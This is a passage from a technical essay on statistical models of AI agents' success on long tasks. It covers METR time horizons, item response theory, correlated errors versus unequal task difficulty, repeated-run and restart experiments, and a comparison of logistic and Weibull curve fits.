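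The spread this requires isn't extreme. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the chance of success on the median task halves every hour. On the hardest tenth of tasks it halves in 18 minutes or less, and on the easiest tenth it takes 6.6 hours or more.

| Task length | Same constant rate for all tasks | Logistic, slope 1 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 91% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% | 70% |
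| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 6% | 16% |

With slope 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives 15 minutes, which matches METR's measurement, while Ord's half-life model predicts 19 minutes. One noisy estimate isn't enough to choose between the two curves.

Later agents have flatter curves. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in a note for METR, and elsewhere an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. The first is about seven times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.7.

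Constant-rate tasks can produce slopes below 1 as well. The Weibull success curve is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s is the scale and k is the shape. Averaging Weibull curves over an exponential spread, with the same integral as before, gives a logistic curve with slope k. So we only need to show that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is a mixture of constant-rate tasks.

For k = 1/2, we can draw a number Z from a standard normal distribution for each task and give the task the failure rate 1/(2sZ²). The average success rate is then exactly e^(−√(t/s)). For other values of k below 1, the result follows from a theorem of Sergei Bernstein, which says that a curve starting at 1 is a mixture of constant-rate curves if and only if its successive derivatives alternate in sign, so that it falls, falls ever more slowly, and so on. Every Weibull curve with k up to 1 meets this condition, and so does every logistic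 curve with slope up to 1.

Pooling tasks with constant failure rates cannot produce a curve with k or slope above 1, because the failure rate of such a curve starts at zero and rises. Ord dropped his claim after Weibull fits gave k below 1 for every model. Pooling alone could therefore explain those fits, even if no agent's failure rate fell during a task.

This explanation depends on two conditions. First, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, and if they are easier per minute, the curve will be flatter than the mixture formula implies. Second, the mixture must contain some tasks with enormous failure rates, because the average rate is infinite when k or the slope is below 1. An agent would fail such tasks almost at once, however short they were. Barry does observe that models occasionally fail tasks that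 should be very easy.

### Item response theory

The derivation shows that tasks of unequal difficulty could produce METR's curves, but an analyst still has to measure how unequal they are. Designers of school exams have a similar problem, because a student's raw mark depends on which questions were on the exam, and how hard a question appears depends on who attempted it. Item response theory estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, using the record of who answered which questions correctly.

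The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds of a correct answer, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A candidate with ability 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. When strong candidates miss a question, its estimated difficulty rises, and so does the estimated ability of anyone who answers it correctly.

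The two-parameter version multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Everyone can answer "What is 3 × 2?", so that question doesn't distinguish between candidates. A short proof has high discrimination if good students usually manage it and weak ones never do.

For AI systems, the agents are the candidates and the tasks are the questions. METR's logistic curve is almost an item response model, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty, so two tasks of the same length are equally hard by assumption. METR also gives each agent its own slope, whereas the exam model gives each question its own slope.

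The time a task takes humans is a good stand-in for its difficulty over a wide range. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks by fitting a two-parameter model to their results, and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variance in difficulty. Because the tasks range from seconds to more than 20 hours, the remaining 19% leaves room for large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

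Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, modeled the relation between task time and difficulty as a curve instead of a straight line. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rises roughly linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted held-out tasks better than the straight-line model on all twelve measures they used, and most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

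METR's repeated runs of each agent on each task are direct evidence that length leaves out something important. If length alone set the chance of success and runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Nguyen and Fithian needed more than a difficulty score for each task to model this, because some tasks also suit particular agents better than others.

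### Moss's reanalysis

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted a two-parameter item response model in which each task's difficulty is the sum of two parts. One part rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. The other is random and makes the task easier or harder than others of its length.

The random part is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task about 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22. If the random part is normally distributed, about two thirds of hour-long tasks are as hard as average tasks that take between 13 minutes and 4.7 hours, and about one in six is harder than an average 4.7-hour task.

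Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, "80% success on hour-long tasks" can mean two things. Moss's "typical" 80% horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of tasks of that length drawn at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because, when success rates are already high, unusually hard tasks lower them more than unusually easy tasks raise them.

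Suppose an agent's odds of success on a task of average difficulty are 4 to 1, or 80%. On an easier task of the same length, the odds are 16 times better (64 to 1, or 98.5%), and on a harder one they are 16 times worse (1 to 4, or 20%). The average success rate over the three tasks is only 66%. If the odds on the task of average difficulty are even, the other two success rates are 94% and 6%, and the average is 50%. This is why the typical and marginal versions of the 50% horizon agree.

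Moss estimates that the typical and marginal horizons at 80% success differ by roughly a factor of ten. His figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are further apart, at 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one. He argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, since a user's next task is rarely of exactly average difficulty.

He attributes the gap to the unexplained difficulty alone, but a spread of 4.7 is too small to produce it if that difficulty is normally distributed. In the most extreme case, an agent either always passes or always fails any given task. It then succeeds on 80% of tasks of some length if it can handle tasks up to 0.84 standard deviations harder than average, which corresponds to a factor of 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, in length. The typical and marginal horizons therefore differ by a factor of 3.7, or less if success on each task is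 partly a matter of chance. Something else in the model must account for the rest of the gap, possibly discrimination, which also varies from task to task. Tasks with low discrimination, on which strong agents do only slightly better than weak ones, lower the average success rate even at very short lengths.

The gap between the typical and marginal definitions matters less for forecasts of growth. If horizons keep growing exponentially, Moss's model predicts that they will reach one month at 80% success in February 2029 on the typical definition and in October 2030 on the marginal one. Four growth curves fit the data about equally well in his model, and switching to an accelerating one moves the marginal date forward to January 2029.

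### The replies from Kwa and Barry

Moss had originally written that METR's published figures were roughly typical horizons and so overstated what agents can do. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because the data near one hour on its fitted curve include every run on every task of about that length, whether easy or hard. For the model Moss took to be Claude Opus 4.5, his typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal one was 5 minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes.

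Barry agreed with Kwa. Moss withdrew his claim that METR measures the typical horizon, but he doubted that it could be measuring the marginal horizon either, because that seems to require averaging over the random differences between tasks.

Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. The formula 1/(1 + t/h) gives the exact average success rate over all the tasks in that pool without using any task's individual failure rate. A curve fitted to all the runs already averages over the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also define the time horizon by the average success rate over tasks of a given length.

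A weakness of METR's method is that it reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon instead of estimating it separately. Kwa acknowledges that an agent can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving on tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

Barry's own Bayesian model also uses the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's marginal estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about an eighth of METR's. Barry cautioned that his data selection probably raised his estimates somewhat, and that most of them fell within METR's uncertainty ranges.

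### Noisy human times

Barry guessed that the two models disagree because they treat human times differently. METR asks skilled engineers to do a task and averages the successful times. If nobody has attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates the time instead. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without a usable measurement at 29%. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR (2026) reports them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

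Moss's model treats every human time as exact, so any error in a time shows up as unexplained difficulty. If a researcher records a two-hour task as taking 30 minutes, it will look unusually hard for a 30-minute task. Barry separated tasks with measured times from those with estimated times and defined his horizons by the measured ones.

In a later note for METR, Barry calculated that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. For tasks with only an estimate, errors of that size could account for nearly half of the variance Moss found. The real spread in difficulty would then be a factor of about 3.1 per standard deviation instead of 4.7.

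These errors also flatten METR's curve. Some tasks recorded as short are really long, and agents fail them, which lowers success at the short end and shortens the 80% horizon. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks recorded as longest, which probably makes the 50% horizons of the strongest agents too long.

To see how much this matters, Barry added further noise to the recorded times, refitted the curves, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by about 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. He roughly guesses that 80% horizons across models should be about 20% longer, but he can't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. That is much less than the doubling in his earlier model.

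Other checks suggest that noise in the human times is only part of the explanation. Kwa reports that in an earlier analysis, adding random errors to the human times had little effect on METR's results. Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model to allow for errors in the human times. He then widened the assumed error for tasks whose times were estimated, to match Barry's remark that only about 60% of such estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the measured times, and the results changed little.

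Whether to correct for noise in the length estimates depends on how the horizon will be used. If a user knows that a task would take a skilled person an hour, the corrected curve gives the better forecast. But most people who hand over a task guess its length, as METR's researchers sometimes had to, so the flatter, uncorrected curve may be closer to the success rates they will see.

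## Telling correlated errors from unequal difficulty

Dependent steps and tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same success curve, but they call for different remedies. If an agent fails long tasks because its errors carry over to later steps, its developers should train it to notice and repair them. That training won't help much if the agent fails because some tasks are beyond its ability.

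### Why one result per task is not enough

Economists faced this problem in employment records, where people who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may itself make people less employable, for example by eroding their skills, or some people may have been less employable all along. James Heckman, who worked on this around 1980, called the first effect true state dependence. The second explanation is unobserved heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people that the records don't show, and it can produce the same pattern even if unemployment does no damage.

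An AI agent's failures can cluster because one failure makes the next more likely (true state dependence) or because some tasks are harder than others (unobserved heterogeneity). SWE-agent's edits succeeded less often after each failed attempt, which could be due to either.

With one pass/fail result per task, an evaluator can calculate only a success rate at each length. Pooling tasks that each have a constant failure rate can reproduce any Weibull curve with k up to 1. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a falling failure rate whether agents become more reliable as they work. Adding tasks makes the curve more precise but doesn't settle the question.

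Comparing two agents can help tell unequal difficulty from correlated errors. Take the earlier pool, in which half the tasks have a 1% failure rate per step and half have 10%, and suppose a weaker agent fails twice as often on every task. At the first step, the pooled failure rates are 5.5% and 11%. After ten steps, the rates among runs that have not yet failed are 3.5% and 4.1%, because the weaker agent has already failed more of the hard tasks. If all the tasks were alike and both agents' failure rates fell by the same proportion as they worked, the weaker agent's rate would stay twice as high at every step.

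The econometricians Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder proved in 1982 that this kind of comparison can separate the two explanations. Their proof requires that the observed difference multiplies every failure rate by the same factor, and that the average failure rate in the pool is finite. Both conditions are doubtful for AI agents. Some tasks suit particular agents, so the factor varies from task to task. And pooling alone can produce a Weibull curve with k below 1 only if the average rate is infinite. With k = 1/2, an agent that fails four times as often as another on every task has a pooled failure rate exactly twice as high at every length. The same doubling could appear if all tasks were alike and both agents' failure rates fell as they worked.

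Other experiments depend less on such assumptions. The table shows what each account predicts when it acts alone.

| Account | Repeated runs of one task | Order of errors within a run | Restart with an error inserted | Chain compared with the product of its parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal tasks | Mostly all succeed or all fail | No pattern | No effect on later steps | Equal |
| Shared cause that varies between runs | Mixed results | No pattern if it lasts the whole run | No effect on later steps | Above |
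| Carry-over | Mixed results | Errors follow errors | Later steps do worse | Below, if small slips build up |
| Bottleneck step | Mixed results, with failures at the same step | Errors at one step | No effect on later steps | Equal |

### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its success rate on a single run is 50%, and it solves 50% of the tasks eight times in a row. If every run of every task is instead a coin flip, the success rate on a single run is still 50%, but the agent solves only 0.4% of the tasks eight times in a row.

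Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed. If runs are independent and all tasks are equally hard, it equals the single-run success rate raised to the power k.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents serve simulated customers. Khanal and colleagues cite its result for GPT-4o, which solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and 25% on all eight runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, the eight-run figure would have been 2%. If the model had always solved some tasks and never the others, it would have been 61%. GPT-4o is long outdated, but the example shows that the actual figure can fall well between these extremes.

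Different spreads of difficulty can produce these same two numbers. The model might always solve a quarter of the tasks and have a 48% chance on each of the others. Or it might have an 88% chance on each of 69% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Both mixtures give a 61% chance of success on one run and a 25% chance of success on all eight. For two runs, the first gives 42% and the second 54%, so an evaluator who reports pass^k for every k up to eight can tell them apart.

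Two runs per task are enough to detect unequal difficulty. If runs of the same task are independent, the probability that both succeed (pass²) minus the square of the single-run success rate equals the variance of the success rate across tasks. This variance is zero when all tasks are equally hard.

Khanal and colleagues ran every task three times, but their variance amplification factor, one of their main statistics, doesn't use the repeats in this way. It divides the variance of success across long tasks by the variance across short ones. The four strongest models had factors of 2.37 or more, and the other six had 1.26 or less. Khanal and colleagues read a high factor as a sign of capability.

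Nearly all of this follows from the average success rates. The variance of a pass/fail outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7% of the shorter tasks and 72.7% of the longer ones, which gives a variance ratio of 2.35, close to the reported factor of 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, both figures are 1.26. The ratio would be the same whether the runs in each set of three always agreed or were independent, so we can't use it to tell which is closer to the truth.

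In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks that require calls to simulated web services, running each task five times. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once differed by seven percentage points between the best and worst models, while the share it solved all five times differed by 44 points. They conclude that the models differ more in reliability than in best-case ability.

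Even when all tasks are equally hard, two models can solve nearly the same share of tasks at least once in five runs but very different shares all five times. If one model solves every task 60% of the time and another 90%, they solve 99% and nearly 100% of tasks at least once, but 8% and 59% all five times. The at-least-once rates are close because any decent model is likely to solve a task at least once in five runs. To measure unequal difficulty, one has to compare each model's all-five rate with its own single-run rate raised to the fifth power.

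METR's repeated runs give clearer evidence, since far more of the sets were all successes or all failures than length alone would produce.

Repeated runs can't detect a cause of failure that steps share within a run but that changes from run to run. If an agent misreads its goal in a random 30% of runs and every later step then fails, its steps are strongly correlated but its runs are independent, so pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, still equals the single-run success rate to the power k. If the agent misreads the same task every time, repeated runs make that task look hard, and it is hard for this agent, even though a clearer instruction might fix the problem.

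### Step-level logs

A log of whether each step succeeded contains more information, especially if the agent can carry on after an error. Suppose a run has four equally difficult steps and two of them fail. There are six possible orders, and the failures are adjacent in three of them. If the chance of failure is the same at every step of the run, all six orders are equally likely, however hard the task is and however well the agent is performing in that run. If one error makes the next more likely, the failures will be adjacent in more than half of such runs.

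This test can mislead if a task has a difficult stretch, because failures cluster there even if they don't affect one another. Running the same task several times helps, since a difficult stretch produces failures at the same place in every run.

If the first error always ends the run, the order of errors can't be used to tell correlated errors from unequal difficulty. An evaluator then needs to run each task several times and fit a model with a separate difficulty term for each task. The evaluator can use this model to estimate how much dependence remains between the steps of a single task after accounting for its difficulty.

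The ALFWorld measurements by Lin and colleagues come close to this design. They ran Qwen3.5-9B 512 times across 134 household games, an average of almost four runs per game, and Llama-3.1-8B 416 times across the same games. A planner that comes with the simulation calculated how many actions remained until the goal. By default, a step counted as a success if it didn't increase that number.

For Qwen, the correlation between succeeding at a step and having made no earlier errors was 0.079 with all games pooled, but only 0.035 among runs of the same game. More than half of the apparent dependence therefore came from some games being harder than others.

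The answer also changes with the definition of a successful step. The table gives the correlations within games, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| A step succeeds if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't take the agent further from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| is an action the simulation allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
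| brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The default definition of a successful step is so lenient that 96% of Llama's steps qualify, which leaves little variation to measure. Under the strictest definition, steps may appear dependent for reasons other than mistakes. For example, an agent looking for a mug makes no progress while it opens the wrong cupboards, then progresses steadily once it finds the mug, so luck in choosing the first cupboard would produce a correlation. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results under every definition rather than choosing one.

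A positive correlation within games can't be explained entirely by some games being harder than others, but it doesn't show that errors carry over from one step to the next. A bad plan at the start of a run would produce the same correlation by making many later steps fail.

Lin and colleagues also found that in about 60% of the runs with an error under the default definition, the agent later got back to where it had been before the first error, measured by the number of actions remaining. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents ran out of their 50 steps while recovering from their errors.

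The comparison behind this conclusion has the same weakness as the SWE-agent figures. The overall success rate of 51% implies that about 78% of Qwen's runs without an error succeeded. But hard games cause more errors and more failures, so part of the difference between 78% and 10% would exist even if errors did no harm. Comparing runs of the same game would give a fairer estimate.

### How wrong the product can be

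An evaluator doesn't need to know why steps are dependent to judge whether multiplying their success rates is safe. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most the sum, over all steps, of the absolute difference between a step's overall success rate and its success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. The product of these conditional rates is the task's exact success rate. Replacing them with the overall rates one step at a time changes the product by at most the difference between the two rates at each step, because all the other factors are at most 1.

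In the example where one coin flip decides two steps, the second step's two rates are 1 and 0.5, so the limit on the error is 0.5. The actual error is 0.25.

For Qwen in ALFWorld, the product gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, and the observed rate was 62%. That 13-point gap was within the limit of 23 points. At 50 steps, the product gave 14% and the observed rate was 27%, but the limit had grown to 76 points. Lin and colleagues calculate that in a typical 20-step task the limit exceeds 100 points, and so becomes useless, once correlations reach about 0.13.

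The evaluator also needs enough runs that are still free of errors, and these become scarce quickly. *HospitalBench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of five sub-tasks in a hospital, reports 15 early runs. All 15 passed the first sub-task, 8 passed the second, 4 passed the third, and 2 passed both the fourth and the fifth. The failure rate appears to stay near one half from the second sub-task to the fourth and then drop to zero, but the zero is based on only two runs. Both were on the same chore, which may have been easier than the other two chores.

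### Restarts from a saved state

Restarting an agent from the middle of a run gives stronger evidence about carry-over, because the experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Suppose an agent has completed 20 steps correctly. The experimenter saves the files, the state of every program and the agent's notes, then lets the agent finish the task 100 times from that point. It succeeds 70 times. The experimenter then puts one wrong file name into the saved notes and repeats the test, and the agent succeeds 40 times. The error lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, and unequal difficulty can't explain the drop because the task and the remaining steps are the same in both tests.

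If an agent does equally well with and without an earlier error, later steps don't depend on that error. Restarting the agent just after a suspected bottleneck tests for unequal difficulty instead. For example, if success rises from 40% to 95% when the agent starts with the correct cause of a bug, finding the cause was the hard step.

Restarts can also locate a shared cause. An experimenter can restart the agent with the files from a failing run and fresh notes, or with the notes from that run and fresh files. If the agent recovers with fresh notes, the cause was something it believed, such as a misread goal, and if it recovers only with fresh files, the cause was something it had already done.

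Bigelow and colleagues used this method on the tokens of written reasoning, and Bogdan and colleagues used it on the sentences. Sinha and colleagues applied it to models' work records by inserting errors. Wang and colleagues judged how often restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough, but only by reading the logs, without restarting anything.

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones agents make themselves. An experimenter can instead restart a run from points just before and just after an agent's own mistake. This requires saving the state, which is difficult outside simulations. Wang and colleagues note that when current software restores an agent, the agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

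### Chains of parts measured alone

The simplest test is to measure the success rate on each part of a task separately, join the parts into a chain, and compare the chain's success rate with the product of the separate rates. If the experimenter picks the parts at random, some chains will still be harder than others, but this doesn't bias the average.

Lin and colleagues built chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems or trivia. Qwen2.5-32B answered the four questions in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. The errors were clearly correlated only for mathematics questions in a single conversation, where the correlation was 0.089 (interval 0.023 to 0.159). In that condition, the model completed 42% of the chains, compared with 37% for the product of the step accuracies. For mathematics questions in separate conversations,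 it completed 38%, and the product was 39%.

If no condition had any real correlation, at least one of four such intervals would still exclude zero about 19% of the time. The questions also didn't depend on one another, which removed the main ways an agent's errors could carry over.

Overconfidence mattered much more than correlation. In the same condition, multiplying the model's reported confidence in each answer gave an 84% chance of completing a chain, twice the actual rate.

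When a problem depends on an earlier answer, models often solve both problems at a lower rate than the product of their separate accuracies. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,200 pairs of school mathematics problems, where the answer to the first was a number needed in the second. Most of the models tested, which are now two years old, fell short of the product, and the cheaper model in each family fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as the more expensive one.

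A pair already counts as failed when its first problem is wrong, so errors carried over from that problem can't explain the shortfall. The model must do worse on the first problem when a second one follows it, or worse on the second even after getting the first right. Hosseini and colleagues found both. Some models overlooked details in the first problem because the prompt contained another one. Models also missed second problems that they could solve alone, although their accuracy fell little when the first problem was present but irrelevant. Using the earlier answer is an extra step that testing each problem alone doesn't measure.

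*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the test to 25 models and longer chains. It replaces a number in each problem with a variable that depends on the previous answer, and counts a chain as solved only if every answer is right. The forecast below is the single-problem accuracy raised to the power of the chain's length.

| Model and problem set | One problem | Chain length | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
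| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Qwen3-235B comes close to the forecast on one year's competition problems but falls far below it on the next year's, although its accuracy on single problems is almost the same in both years. An independent-step model can't explain this difference. Few errors came from misusing an earlier answer. As chains grew longer, mistakes within the problems increased rapidly, and models often stopped after answering only some of the problems. If a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning, solving one problem leaves less for the others, as in the earlier example of an agent whose budget covers only two of three steps.

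Training results in the same paper also show that accuracy on single problems doesn't determine success on chains. R1-Qwen-7B solved 93.6% of single MATH500 problems and 11.8% of eight-problem chains. Training on single problems raised its single-problem accuracy to 95.6% but lowered its success on chains to 8.4%. Training on four-problem chains instead raised the two figures to 94.6% and 50.6%. The independent-step formula predicts between 59% and 70% success on the eight-problem chains for all three versions, and only the version trained on chains comes near that.

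A model can also know each fact in a question and fail to combine them. The compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues described in 2022, is the share of questions for which a model gets both parts right and the whole wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) finds it in newer models too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models correctly answered at least 19 of 20 questions for each part, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Typically, they did the first step and stopped, answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The difficulty of the facts can't explain these mistakes, since the models knew nearly all of them.

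A chain's success rate can be compared with the product of its tasks' individual success rates only if both are measured on the same tasks. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds 347 chains, each of two to four desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and the best result among four current agents was 31%. But its single-task reference is a published score on all of OSWorld, and the chains use only 189 of those tasks. The 31% could therefore be above or below the product for the tasks in the chains.

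The largest excess over the product of the subtask rates comes from Wan and colleagues. Models passed 93% of the subtasks in APIFlow-Bench when they did them separately. They passed 61% of the chains of 20 subtasks, or 74% excluding chains that no model passed. Wan and colleagues report that success on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product, and conclude that the independent-error account doesn't fit.

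Their chains don't require 20 separate successes, however. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls, because later subtasks often don't need the earlier ones. A chain also requires only one final answer, while 20 separate subtasks require 20. This matters because 77% of the failed runs did the work correctly but failed to deliver the result properly.

Suppose the same is true of separate subtasks, so that the 7% failure rate is made up of 5.4 points of delivery errors and 1.6 points of errors in the work. A chain that needs all 20 pieces of work but only one delivery then succeeds 68% of the time with independent errors, while 0.93²⁰ is 23%. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this assumption, but it would account for most of the excess without any correlation.

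## Success curves and extrapolation to longer or more reliable work

Most evaluators don't restart runs or log every step, so they know only how often an agent succeeds on tasks of each length. They fit a curve to these success rates to estimate how the agent would do on longer tasks, or how short a task must be for it to almost never fail. Several curves fit METR's data about equally well. For a strong agent, the choice between them changes the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2, but it can change the 99% horizon by a factor of ten or more.

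### How METR fits its curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and each agent attempts each task about six to eight times. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). It chooses the 50% horizon h and the slope β that make the observed results most probable. Tasks in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

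Once h and β are known, every other horizon follows. The longest task an agent completes with probability s is

h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) at 80% and h × (1/99)^(1/β) at 99%. A small error in β matters little near 50% but a lot at 99%.

To estimate uncertainty, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

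Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Alexander Barry explains in his note for METR that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Ord's half-life model has no adjustable slope. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which is commonly used to study how long patients or machines survive. It adds a shape parameter, k, that lets the failure rate rise or fall with task length. The probability of success on a task of length t is 0.5^((t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. Ord's model is the special case k = 1.

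Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. Larger models had longer horizons, but k had no clear relation to model size.

Ord accepted the result in February because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him because, as he pointed out, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He observed that k had stayed near 0.6 as models improved, so progress had come from a lower failure rate at every length rather than a change in the curve's shape. With k = 0.6, halving the failure rate everywhere makes the 50% horizon 3.2 times as long, whereas with a constant rate (k = 1) it would only double.

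Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's fit gave Claude Opus 4.5 a k similar to other models'. Its 50% horizon was outstanding but its 80% horizon was ordinary, so he had expected a lower k, closer to the human value. He suggests that the data on any single model may be too few and too noisy to show a lower k.

The Weibull curve fits better than a constant failure rate, but no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. When he analysed all the models together, the logistic fitted slightly better.

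Hamilton interprets k below 1 as good news for long runs because it suggests that agents get better as a run goes on. But pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can also push k below 1, and Hamilton says that length and difficulty are "basically the same thing" in these data.

The human figure may also be too low. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the people METR timed often failed for reasons that weren't relevant to the task. Such failures can happen on short tasks as well as long ones, which flattens the curve and lowers k. The gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that people correct their errors better than agents do.

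### A one-hour horizon under three curves

The table compares three agents that each have a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull curve has k = 0.6, and the logistic curve has slope 0.83, which makes the two equally steep at one hour.

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-minute tasks | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 76% |
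| Success on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.002% | 3% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves stay within four percentage points of each other from five minutes to four hours, which is why Hamilton's comparison ended in a tie. The curve for a constant failure rate is clearly different from both at four hours.

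The curves separate at the shortest and longest tasks, where data are scarce. To tell 94% from 97% on one-minute tasks, an evaluator would need more than 200 independent tasks of that length, about as many as METR has across all lengths. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't help much, because an agent's runs on one task mostly agree. About 50 tasks of 16 hours would be enough to tell 3% from 9%, but METR has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, a number it raised from 14 in January 2026. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the comparable tasks would take a person more than 250 hours.

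In the table, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a fifth of the logistic curve's. The gap is wider in Hamilton's fits, where Ord puts it at a factor of 20. The curves in the table have the same slope at one hour, whereas Hamilton fitted each curve separately, so the fitted slopes could differ.

Hamilton criticises the logistic curve for making failure on short tasks seem almost impossible. Under the Weibull curve, the chance of failure also approaches zero as tasks get shorter, but more slowly. If a user tolerates only a tenth as many failures, the longest acceptable task becomes ten times shorter under a constant failure rate, about 16 times shorter under the logistic curve in the table, and about 46 times shorter under the Weibull curve.

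### Barry's comparison of curves

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard fit in March 2026. Some were variations on the logistic curve, including one that gave every agent the same slope and another that capped the success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that even people fail about one trivial task in 100 or 200. He also fitted a Weibull curve, curves that fall more gradually at the ends, and methods that estimate the shape from the data.

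For each agent, he tested them by leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. Leaving out whole families matters because a curve already fitted to a near-copy of a task has an unfair advantage in predicting it.

The logistic curve with one slope for all agents did best on both of Barry's measures of error. The Weibull curve and most other versions of the logistic came next, with about equal results. Barry had first tried pulling each agent's slope toward the average, and the more strongly he did this, the better the predictions became. Estimating a separate slope for each agent therefore seems to add more noise than information.

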